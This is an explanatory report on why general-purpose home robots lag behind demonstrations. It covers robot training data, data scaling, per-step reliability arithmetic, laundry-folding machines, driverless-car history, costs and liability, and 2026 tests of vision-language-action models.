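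An AI agent can use all three well. Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 tasks that their own trained policy did badly. During practice, Astra saved the scene just before a difficult step, tried the step, read from the simulator which goals it had met, then restored the scene and tried again. In the tests that followed, without these aids, it averaged a Q-score of 0.639, against 0.108 for the trained policy. The comparison favours Astra, since the team picked most of the 14 tasks because Astra had already done better on them in trials. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), several cooperating agents practised in parallel copies of a simulated house, with 128 attempts for each task.

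Astra's method would not work in a real kitchen without large changes. The simulator stopped while Astra was thinking, so a typical attempt took about 38 minutes, 17 times longer than the events it simulated. In a real kitchen, milk would have kept heating during those pauses and boiled over.

Automatic scoring also helps only if the robot sometimes succeeds. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail by trial and error. When they rewarded it only for driving in the nail, it never learned. When they added rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better. So even in simulation, a robot may need examples from people before it can learn much from practice.

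### Where more robot data could come from

Open robot datasets have grown very quickly. Karl Pertsch, an organiser of the shared dataset Open X-Embodiment, says in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the largest ones used in research around 2023 held only a few tens of hours of data. By 2026, the largest open dataset, ABC-130K, had 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. The biggest private collections are much larger, but their hours are of very different kinds.

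| Collection | Hours | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR, 2026 | 1,950 | People teleoperating a simulated robot |
| ABC-130K, 2026 | 3,500 | Robots performing tasks |
| Allen Institute for AI, 2026 | 5,704 | Simulated movements generated by a program |
| Physical Intelligence, for π0 | About 10,000 | Robots performing household and other tasks |
| Ambi Robotics, by January 2025 | About 190,000 | Machines sorting parcels |
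| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | Manipulation in many settings, by the company's own count |

Simulation is the cheapest source of training data, and it has worked very well for legged robots. After the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated training, a model from the company Skild could control a four-legged robot even when engineers sawed its legs in half. Simulators are less reliable for manipulation, where small errors in friction and contact matter a great deal. The Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome this by generating training movements in 94,200 different simulated scenes. A real robot that had learned from them could do several simple tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers left out cloth, food that changes shape, liquids and close-fitting parts, which excludes much of laundry and most of cooking.

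A little real data may go further when mixed with simulation. In a study cited by the robot GPT post, Nvidia researchers and others combined ten real demonstrations of a task with about 1,000 simulated ones. This is encouraging for tasks that a simulator can represent, but the same ratio may not work for tasks that are hard to simulate, such as handling a wet napkin.

Teleoperation avoids the simulator's errors because a real robot handles real objects. But it is slow, since eight hours of work gives only eight hours of data, as Goldberg explains in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). The recordings can also show too few mistakes to teach a robot how to recover from them. Larchenko and colleagues found that BEHAVIOR's demonstrations, which came from skilled operators, contained almost no recoveries, and that a single failed grasp ended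 many of their robot's attempts. When they added 70 recordings of people correcting its failures at setting up a coffee station, its average Q-score rose from 0.267 to 0.367, though a difference that large could easily have been due to chance.

Videos of people are far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would fill a third of his gap if robots could learn from it directly. But flat video doesn't capture the fingers' exact positions in space or the forces involved. Some companies are recording videos specifically to train robots. In May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean any apartment in New York for free and sent cleaners with cameras under the brims of their baseball caps, to sell the recordings to robot makers. Other firms put workers in gloves or exoskeletons that record their movements more precisely and make the workers move a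 bit like robots.

Laboratories can also pool the data they already have. Open X-Embodiment combined 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, with about a million recorded movements in all. Robot data is harder to pool than text because a word is the same in every document, whereas a movement that lets one robot pick up a mug may make a robot with longer fingers knock it over.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels, or about one for every seven seconds of data. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in to help. Customers pay for the sorting, so the data is nearly free. Ambi has already used it to move from sorting parcels to stacking them, which is quite a different skill.

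So far this has worked only where the objects vary but the place and the task stay much the same. A parcel-sorting robot, for example, never works at a sink. Deepak Pathak, who runs Skild, calls the general difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem: a robot has to be useful before people will let it collect data in their homes, but it probably needs that data to become useful.

### How much does extra data help?

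Researchers can predict roughly how much extra data will improve a language model. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a model's error at predicting text falls as a power law, in proportion to *D*^−0.095, where *D* is the amount of training data. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.095, or about 0.94, a reduction of 6%. Companies could plan around this small improvement because the pattern held over a very wide range.

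The most careful study of data scaling in robotics is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), from Yang Gao's group at Tsinghua University. Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, then ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar places improved roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at each of two tasks, in new rooms and with new objects.

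That is a serious problem for any argument that counts only years of data. An hour in each of 1,000 kitchens should teach a robot much more than 1,000 hours in one kitchen, so Ambi's 22 years of parcel data may be less useful to a household robot than a few well-planned weeks in people's homes. The finding also suggests that Goldberg's 100,000 years greatly overstates the data needed for a single simple chore. The study doesn't cover how much data a robot would need for all the chores in a house, or for long ones such as cooking dinner, where each step depends on the one before.

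The Q-score of Larchenko and colleagues' trained policy on the 50 original BEHAVIOR tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year. They credit longer training, demonstrations of 50 more tasks, a better model and bug fixes, but they did not test these separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from data.

### More data or more engineering?

At a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate among six leading roboticists on whether data would solve robotics. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that MIT's Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued that it would. Rus said that neat physical models break down outside controlled settings, and that nobody can write down the physics of folding laundry well enough to program a robot to do it. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness.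 As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned that without models, engineers risk building systems that work and then suddenly fail. Aude Billard of EPFL doubted that the success of language models would carry over to robotics, because real robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Kaelbling's objection would still apply even if Billard's were resolved. With unlimited data, a robot might rarely drop a knife, but its makers could still be unable to predict when it would.

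Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually beat engineered methods, as it has elsewhere in AI, but he disagrees about how to get there. He wants companies to combine neural networks with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules, based on geometry and physics, that engineers can test and replace one at a time. He expects this to make robots reliable enough to sell, and the robots sold would then collect the missing data. His examples are Ambi, in which he has a stake, and Waymo's robot taxis, though both do a much narrower range of work than a household robot would.

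Supporters of the data approach mostly agree with Brooks that the recordings need to include touch. Tedrake said that robots need sensors for force and touch, and Rus's group records volunteers' fingertip pressure as they chop vegetables and pour liquids. They differ from Brooks mainly in how soon they expect such recordings to be good and plentiful enough to matter.

The leading BEHAVIOR teams combined data with engineering. He and colleagues trained a large network on all 20,000 demonstrations, but they also used a conventional algorithm to time some of the robot's movements and wrote rules to stop the gripper from closing too early. GPT-6 Astra also relied on an ordinary controller to move the simulated joints. The model set a goal, such as a position for the gripper, and the controller calculated how the arm should get there.

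Larchenko and colleagues say that improving these tools helped Astra more than rewording its instructions. At first, Astra estimated positions from ordinary pictures and missed objects by centimetres. The team then let it use the simulated depth camera, which was accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre. No household robot has a camera that good, and a real depth camera may get no reading from a drinking glass.

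## Why does a working demonstration take years to become a useful product?

Even with good cameras and plenty of data, a robot that rarely makes a mistake can be bad at a long chore. Emptying a dishwasher might take 50 steps, such as gripping a plate, lifting it clear of the rack and setting it on a shelf. Suppose that the robot gets each step right 99% of the time, that a single mistake ruins the job, and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. The chance of finishing is then

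0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Suppose a robot does a 50-step task, gets each step right 99% of the time, and fails the task if it makes any mistake. It would fail about two times in five. At 99.9% per step, it would finish about 95% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it would need 99.98% per step, or one mistake in about 5,000 steps.

A robot that succeeds in 61% of attempts is good enough for a demonstration, because a company that needs one successful take for a video has about a 94% chance of getting it within three attempts. A household that buys the robot also gets the 39% of attempts that fail, including those in which it drops a plate.

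### Clustered mistakes and second tries

In real homes, errors are not independent from step to step, and this can make the average completion rate look better while making the product worse. Suppose the robot never errs in nine homes out of ten, but gets 10% of steps wrong in the tenth, which has poor light and a lot of clear glass. It still gets 99% of steps right on average. Because all the mistakes happen in one home, it now finishes about 90% of all jobs, but in that home it finishes only one in 200. A company that tested the robot only in the nine easy homes would think it was ready to sell.

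One mistake can also cause another. If the robot puts a bowl down at an angle, the next bowl is harder to stack, so a success rate measured on tidy shelves may not hold for a whole job.

Retrying failed steps helps a great deal. Suppose again that each step fails 1% of the time, but that the robot notices half of its failures and retries those steps once, with the same 99% chance of success. It then finishes 78% of jobs instead of 61%. If it notices nine failures in ten, it finishes about 95%, almost as many as if each step failed a tenth as often. The remaining failures are mostly those it didn't notice. A failure that it notices but can't undo, such as a broken glass, counts the same as an unnoticed one in this calculation.

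Published scores don't always separate these cases. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models, divides towel folding into four steps, each worth up to one point. A grasp that takes several tries or a crooked fold earns half a point. A robot that does three steps perfectly and then lets the towel slip scores three out of four, while one that fumbles every step but ends with a crookedly folded towel scores two. Most households would prefer the second robot, though the scoring does help researchers see which step needs work.

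How reliable a robot needs to be depends on how much harm a failure does. A robot that does a job once a day with 95% success will fail about 18 times a year. That is tolerable if a failure means a crooked towel, but not if it means a gas ring left on. If the robot doesn't report its failures, somebody has to check its work every day, which can take nearly as long as doing the job.

### Folding laundry, 2010 to 2022

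In 2010, a laboratory robot folded single towels in 50 out of 50 trials, but about a decade later two companies had failed to turn laundry folding into a product. Maitin-Shepard, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2010), at the University of California, Berkeley, reported the trials in *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues*. Their two-armed robot also folded a pile of five towels. It picked up a randomly dropped towel, held it in front of its cameras, looked for the corners and changed its grip until it could fold the towel. IEEE Spectrum stressed that the robot had never seen these towels before.

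Fifty successes in a row do not prove that a robot is highly reliable. A robot that succeeds 94% of the time would still complete 50 trials without a failure about one time in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 consecutive successes.

The robot was also slow. A reader commenting on Boing Boing's *Robot folds laundry* (2010) quoted the paper's average time of 1,478 seconds per towel, or about 25 minutes. Pieter Abbeel, who led the work, told the University of California (2011) that matching the pixels in two camera images took two or three seconds, and that the robot had to repeat this from many viewpoints. According to NPR's *Robots Are Really Bad At Folding Towels* (2015), his team eventually cut the time to a minute and a half. The robot could still fail on a bundled-up sock. Towels are about the easiest laundry to fold, since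 they are rectangular and have no inside.

Two companies meanwhile tried to sell folding machines. Seven Dreamers, a Tokyo firm, unveiled a prototype of its Laundroid in 2015. It looked like a large cupboard. The owner put clean clothes in a drawer at the bottom, and robot arms inside picked up each item while cameras and software identified it and worked out how to fold it. Which? (2018) reported that the machine took five to ten minutes per shirt, so a load of 25 items would have taken about two to four hours. The company expected people to run it overnight, when speed matters little.

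A machine that runs overnight has to work without anyone watching, and the Laundroid evidently could not. Engadget (2019) reports that a version shown in 2018 struggled with basic T-shirts from outside a carefully prepared basket. Seven Dreamers had raised more than ¥10 billion and planned to charge ¥1.85 million, about $16,000, for the machine (The Japan Times, 2019). When the company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, it had missed two sales dates and owed about ¥2.2 billion. A spokesman said it had run out of funds and had found it difficult to make the robot good enough. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* attributes the failure to poor performance, large size and an unrealistic price. It says the machine was launched in 2018 to "virtually zero sales", while The Japan Times says it never went on sale.

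FoldiMate, a Californian company, left the hardest part of the problem, finding a sleeve in a heap of laundry, to the customer. Popular Science's *It's 2018 and robots still won't do our laundry* (2018) describes a prototype in which the user fastened each garment with two clips. In early 2019 the company said the machine could fold about 25 pieces in under five minutes and would cost about $980, according to Michigan Public's *The fastest ever laundry-folding robot is here* (2022). It could not fold socks or sheets. The company stopped posting on Twitter in April 2020, and its website later disappeared. It gave no clear public account of what went wrong.

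*SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) used two robot arms with simple grippers and an overhead camera. The robot grabs a crumpled shirt at two points and flings it out, as a person shakes out a sheet, then drags or lifts the parts that are still creased. After every move it takes another picture, and a neural network either picks the next move or classifies the shirt as smooth enough to fold. The network learned from 4,300 examples, all collected with the same T-shirt over about 20 hours.

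SpeedFolding folded that T-shirt in 14 of 15 trials, taking 109 seconds on average when it succeeded. It folded a new T-shirt of a different colour and stiffness in 12 of 15 trials, averaging 141 seconds. These rates slightly overstate how reliable the system was, since Avigal and colleagues left out trials that ended early because the software could not plan a movement.

The experiment shows the value of second tries. The grippers held on to the familiar shirt in just over 96% of grasps. If a shirt needed six moves and any lost grip meant failure, 96% per move would give a success rate of only 78%. The robot did much better because dropping a shirt does no more harm than crumpling it, so the robot could look at the shirt again and start over.

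| Machine | Time per item | Success | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley towel robot, 2010 | 20 to 25 minutes | 50 of 50 single towels | About $400,000 for the robot |
| Laundroid, 2018 | 5 to 10 minutes | Poor with unprepared clothes | About $16,000, planned |
| FoldiMate, 2019 | 12 seconds, by the company's claim, with a person clipping in each item | Not known | About $980, planned |
| SpeedFolding, 2022 | About 2 minutes | 93% for a familiar T-shirt, 80% for a new one | $58,000 for a similar robot |

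At SpeedFolding's speed, folding 25 shirts would take about 50 minutes. A dry cleaner cited by Michigan Public estimates that a person folds an average load in 20 minutes. After 12 years of research, robots folded at least ten times faster but were still too slow, too expensive and too limited for a home. Learned policies developed after 2024 let robots handle a wider range of clothes.

### Driverless cars and the long tail

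Driverless cars are the best-documented example of a technology that worked in demonstrations long before it worked as a product. Brooks dates the first convincing drive to 1987, when a van from Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove itself 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. The people inside kept their hands off the controls.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, then held three races. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. The best one covered a little over seven miles before it got stuck. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's car won in just under seven hours. In November 2007, six teams completed a 60-mile course on a disused air base, where their cars had to obey traffic rules and drive among other moving vehicles. Google hired leading members of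 the winning teams and in 2009 started its own project, which later became the company Waymo.

Anyone who drew a line through those three races would have expected driverless taxis soon. Several companies promised them.

| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013: several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Cars that assist a driver, who remains responsible |
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Not done by then |
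| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis at scale in big cities | 2019 | Missed; its subsidiary Cruise gave the public driverless rides from 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; Tesla began a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car |

The delay came largely from the long tail, the many rare situations that together cause a large share of failures. Brooks wrote in 2017 about temporary signs that a driver has to read, streets that nobody can get through without bending the law, and police officers and tow-truck drivers who direct traffic by gesture. A car may go years without meeting any particular one of these, but it will meet something similar quite often.

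A simple model shows why progress slows down. Suppose a self-driving car can encounter 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in a million miles on average, so that it encounters one about every 100 miles. Suppose also, optimistically, that engineers permanently fix each kind after the first encounter. After a million miles of testing, the car has encountered 63% of the kinds, but it still encounters a new one about every 270 miles. After five million miles, it encounters a new one about every 15,000 miles, roughly once a year for an ordinary driver. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each ten times rarer, the car starts with the same rate of odd situations but needs 50 million miles of testing to get down to one new kind every 15,000 miles.

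A demonstration, unlike a product, only has to handle common situations. A 60-mile race might include no rare situations, or one that the organisers chose.

In a particularly bad example in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The taxi's software misjudged the collision and pulled over to the side of the road. That is normally sensible, but the woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because of how the company had described the accident to officials. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business at the end of 2024.

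### What finally worked

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, 13 years after the last DARPA race. It covered part of the Phoenix suburbs, where the streets are wide and the weather is dry. The company launched before it had a car that could drive everywhere. It chose an area, mapped it in detail, used laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, and expanded only after testing the car there.

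Waymo still has to prepare each new city. Cars with human drivers map the city first, and then specialists test the cars there, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each region, which range from more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area to a few dozen in Denver. UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* reports that service in San Diego opened on 1 September with about 50 square miles, and that late in October the company was about to add almost 250 square miles across San Diego and four other regions.

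Robotaxis also still need people. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* mentions remote operators who help when a car has a problem, and depot staff who charge and maintain the fleet. Remote help shortens the tail of odd situations the car must solve itself, because it can recognise that it needs help and stop safely. A car travelling at city speeds can usually do that, although the Cruise accident shows that even stopping at the kerb can be the wrong thing to do.

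By autumn 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas and giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to report 1,528,823 rides in California in September. According to El Español, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June, and the total was growing by about 50 million miles a quarter. Over that distance, Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower. Waymo published these figures itself and chose where its cars would drive, but its counting method is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

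Deaths are much harder to measure. Traffic in the United States kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death, so a fleet would have to drive about that far without one to show that it is safer. Waymo's total passed 250 million miles only in the second quarter of 2026. A demonstration covers too few miles to provide this evidence.

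Brooks's forecasts for driverless taxis held up fairly well. On 1 January 2018 he predicted a restricted service in one major US city no earlier than 2022 and in ten cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo started before 2022 if the suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city, but it did not reach ten cities before 2025. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September 2026. Brooks correctly expected the service to start in small, restricted areas. He also expected those areas to exclude cars with human drivers, but Waymo's taxis share the road with them.

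He also wrote that the real test was whether the owners of driverless taxis made money. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, doesn't publish Waymo's profits separately. In September 2026 the company arranged to borrow $5 billion to expand. Hubbard notes that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

Widespread use is even further off. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts Waymo's current fleet at about 4,000, or roughly one for every 65,000 cars in the country. In March 2018, Waymo announced plans for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day. It now aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

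A home robot would also face a long tail of rare situations, and probably a worse one. In ASME's *What the Home of the Future is Missing Today*, the roboticist Siddharth Srivastava points out that homes have no lanes or traffic lights to limit what people do. In an anecdote from the same article, the writer's friend was happy with her robot vacuum for most of a year, until it spread a cat's mess over the carpet. She got rid of the robot at once.

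### What an hour of robot work costs

Suppose an engineer solves all of this and sells a home robot for $20,000. If it lasts three years and does one useful hour of work a day, it provides 1,095 hours, and each hour costs

$20,000 ÷ 1,095 ≈ $18.

If repairs cost a tenth of the purchase price each year, they add about $5.50 to the hourly cost. If a remote worker paid $20 an hour has to help for 12 minutes of every hour, supervision adds another $4, bringing the total to about $28.

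A robot's useful hours are the hours of human work it replaces, so a robot that takes two hours to do what a person does in one has done one useful hour. If there is only enough suitable work to replace 20 minutes of a person's time a day, the purchase price alone comes to $55 per useful hour.

In the United States, housekeeping cleaners earn very roughly $17 an hour, and households often pay a cleaning company $30 to $50. The robot looks competitive by the hour, but households usually buy only a few hours of cleaning at a time, for the jobs they dislike most. At $40 an hour, three hours every fortnight cost about $3,100 a year, less than half of the robot's $6,700 before repairs. The cleaner also does bathrooms and stairs, and risks being replaced if the work is bad.

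Most households don't pay anyone to do their chores, so the robot would save them time rather than money. It is worth buying only if they would pay $18 or more to avoid an average hour of chores. Some people with long working days certainly would, but others would not, because chores often fill time that is hard to use for paid work or leisure, such as the five minutes while the kettle boils.

The same calculation applies to the folding machines. A household that does two loads a week, at 20 minutes of folding per load, spends about 104 hours folding over three years. A Laundroid that did all of it would have cost about $154 per hour saved. Reviewed's *Robots will soon be folding your laundry* pointed out that the price would pay for a part-time laundry service. FoldiMate's machine still needed a person for five minutes per load, so it would have saved at most 78 hours, at about $13 each.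 That would have been a reasonable purchase if the machine had worked as claimed and the family didn't mind folding the socks, whereas the Laundroid would have been a poor purchase even if it had worked perfectly.

Businesses can use robots for far more of the day than households can. A warehouse that ran the $20,000 robot for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, would pay about $1.40 an hour over three years. Each Waymo car averages about 18 paid rides a day, and every ride saves a driver's wages. This is a strong reason to expect capable robots in warehouses, hospitals and hotels well before they are common in homes, even if homes were no harder to work in.

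### Children, accidents and liability

Homes also contain small children, who do not keep their distance from robots. Steve Cousins, whose company Relay Robotics makes delivery robots, told ASME that on the first day that one of them worked in a hotel, the team looked through its cameras and saw the toes of a barefoot three-year-old who had come to hug it. The team later found that drunk guests liked to push the robots over.

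Relay's robot is a container on wheels, so it is safe when it stops. A robot with arms may be holding a knife or a pan of hot oil when something goes wrong, and one on two legs falls over if it switches off. Makers can reduce the danger with weak motors, soft coverings and low speeds, but a weak, slow robot does less work per hour, which raises the cost of each task.

Rare accidents become almost certain when enough robots are in use. If a robot seriously injures someone once in a million hours, a laboratory could run it day and night for a century and might never see an accident. If a million households each used one for an hour a day, there would be about 365 serious injuries a year.

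The maker would be liable for many of the accidents a home robot causes. If a robot spills hot soup on a child, the family can sue the company that built it, whereas the family usually bears the cost when a parent does the same. If each serious injury cost the company $1 million, one injury per million hours would add $1 to every hour of work, or about $1,100 over the robot's life. That is affordable, but a company can't set the right price until it knows the accident rate, which it can learn only after many robots have been in homes for some time. A remote operator makes fault harder to assign, since an accident might be due to the operator, the software or the internet connection. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, settles part of this by counting software as a product.

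Few home-robot companies have lasted long enough to face such questions. Henny Admoni of Carnegie Mellon University told ASME that most of the firms that had recently tried to build a mechanical maid no longer existed. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 even though it had sold millions of Roombas. Its founder, Colin Angle, mainly blamed Chinese competition, according to Fortune.

### Slow inventions and fast ones

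Useful inventions often spread slowly even after they work. Josephine Cochrane patented a practical dishwasher in 1886, and at the end of the twentieth century only about half of American homes had one. Early machines were expensive and needed more hot water than many houses could supply.

Brooks gives an example of slow adoption without technical obstacles. By the early 1990s, engineers knew that the internet would run out of addresses, and by 1996 they had defined IPv6, a new system with vastly more. In 2014, 99% of traffic still used the old system. Engineers kept finding ways to stretch the old addresses, so nobody urgently needed to switch. Brooks admits that his own rules of thumb would have predicted universal use of IPv6 by about 2010. Households are in a similar position because they already have a way to get the dishes done.

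Other inventions spread quickly. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and doctors were using them within a few months. About 9% of American households had a television in 1950, and nearly 90% had one in 1960. Microwave ovens were in about one home in seven in 1980 and about four in five in 1990. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release.

X-rays, televisions, microwaves and ChatGPT could all use equipment that people already had. Physics laboratories owned the tubes and photographic plates needed for X-rays, televisions and microwaves plugged into ordinary sockets, and ChatGPT ran in a web browser. Brooks similarly argues that electric cars were a comparatively safe bet for manufacturers because companies had a century of experience with brakes, wheels and windscreen wipers, whereas a hyperloop, a train of sealed capsules in a tube, needs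 almost everything to be invented.

These inventions were also useful from the first day, and most of their failures did little harm. A poor television picture was annoying, and a user could delete a chatbot's bad paragraph. X-rays were the exception. They burned some early doctors and patients, but doctors kept using them because the benefit was so obvious.

How fast these technologies caught on depends partly on when you start counting. John Logie Baird demonstrated television in 1926, and Raytheon sold microwave ovens to restaurants in the late 1940s, so both were expensive or unreliable for decades before the ten years of growth they are known for. X-rays had no such delay. Waymo now adds nearly a fifth of its lifetime mileage every three months, so driverless taxis may be following the same pattern as television.

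A robot vacuum cleaner has most of the same advantages. It plugs into a socket, works on existing floors and usually does no harm when it misses a patch, yet after 14 years on the market Roombas and their rivals had reached only a fifth of vacuum cleaner sales. Evidently these advantages aren't enough if the machine saves only a little work. A general home robot could save much more, and its maker could send an improved policy overnight to every robot it had sold, but the new policy would help only with chores that the robot's existing hands and sensors could manage.

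## What can home robots do without help in late 2026?

By November 2026, no independent test had shown that a home robot could do a range of ordinary tasks in an unfamiliar home without help. Figure reported the best result of any manufacturer, saying that its humanoid made about two in three beds in houses it had never seen. Other systems did much worse in independent tests. The robots that households could buy or hire for general chores mostly relied on a person who could take over remotely.

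### From a camera image to an arm movement

A vision-language-action model repeatedly takes in camera pictures and an instruction and produces the next second or so of movement. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with RT-2, which wrote out each movement as a string of tokens, much as a chatbot writes words. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, but its largest version could produce only one to three movements a second.

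Newer models produce movements faster and more smoothly. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest published design from Physical Intelligence. When someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, one network picks the next small step, such as "open the fridge door". Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current pictures and frames from the previous few seconds. The model turns these pictures into lists of numbers and combines them with the instruction and the robot's joint positions.

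A network with about 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, processes all of this. It started as Gemma 3, a Google model trained on pictures and text, so it could recognise a fridge handle before it had any robot data. A smaller network, the "action expert", then produces the movement commands, 50 at a time. For a robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers, each command consists of 14 numbers.

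It starts with 700 random numbers and corrects them in five steps. At each step,

new numbers = old numbers + ⅕ × correction,

where the network works out the correction from the old numbers, the pictures and the instruction. The random start has a purpose. Some of the people who recorded the training data will have reached round a mug on the left and others on the right, and a network that averaged their movements would push the gripper straight into the mug. With a random start, the numbers settle on one side or the other.

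Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second. The robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands in each batch, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then switches to a new batch based on fresh pictures, so it can react fairly quickly if a spoon slips.

π0.7 also gets two kinds of help that earlier models lacked. A separate image model draws what the cameras should see when the next step is finished, because a picture of a gripper closed on the handle contains more detail than "open the fridge door". And the training recordings carry labels for speed, quality and mistakes. In use, the company always asks for top quality and no mistakes, so the model can learn from clumsy recordings without copying them. When Ai and colleagues trained the model without these labels, adding poorer laundry recordings could make it worse at folding. With the labels, it kept improving.

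### Physical Intelligence's own tests

The company's π0 model of 2024 could fold T-shirts and shorts. *π0.5* (2025) describes a wheeled robot that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in jobs that lasted 10 to 15 minutes. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a third model, which learned partly from its own practice, and extends the laundry test to 11 kinds of item, including socks, jeans and button-up shirts.

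In one test in that paper, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt, already laid flat with the collar facing up, within 200 seconds. That time limit is generous, since SpeedFolding took less time on average in 2022, starting with a crumpled T-shirt. The clearer advance since then is in the variety of clothes that one robot can fold.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had not seen, using 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. They report the share of individual instructions the robot followed, so a partly finished job still earns credit. Across all their experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. They admit that "new" is hard to define because the training data is too large to check fully.

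π0.7 folded a T-shirt in 80% of attempts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who were also using the arms for this job for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. The model therefore adapted a skill to a new body about as well as expert operators did. Matching them is a much lower standard than matching people who fold by hand, since most adults succeed nearly every time.

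Robots still needed a person's help at first with longer new jobs. According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. A person had to talk it through the steps, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The company then used those instructions to train the network that picks the steps, and the robot could do the job alone about as well as it had with coaching.

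A few businesses already use these models. Weave Robotics folds clothes at a San Francisco laundry with robots that run on Physical Intelligence's AI, according to the companies' own account, as reported in 中村's *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (2026). Since October 2026, other firms have been able to apply for a trial service in which they upload recordings of a task and get back a model adapted to it (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). 中村 notes that each customer still has to connect the robot, test it on site and deal with its failures.

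### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure ran the largest published test in real homes. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, its humanoid worked in 30 houses in the San Francisco Bay Area without training data from them or direct human intervention. It had to make a bed, fold towels and put them away, and collect toys and other objects in a basket. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* reports that the robot succeeded in 67% of attempts at beds, 62% at towels and 40% at tidying, or 56% of 420 attempts overall, with no credit for partly finished work.

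If the three results were independent, a household that asked for all three jobs would get them all done about one time in six. Still, because Figure gave no partial credit, these numbers are easier to interpret than an average of instructions followed, and 30 homes is a far better sample than six rooms.

The robot had practised all three jobs elsewhere, but most of its success seems to have come from Index, Figure's collection of more than 16 million videos of people. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a model with the same practice but without Index completed only 9% of attempts. This is some evidence against Brooks's doubts about learning from video, though jobs involving beds, towels and toys need little control of force.

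Figure reported all of these numbers, and no outside group has checked them. The company cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

### What outside testers found

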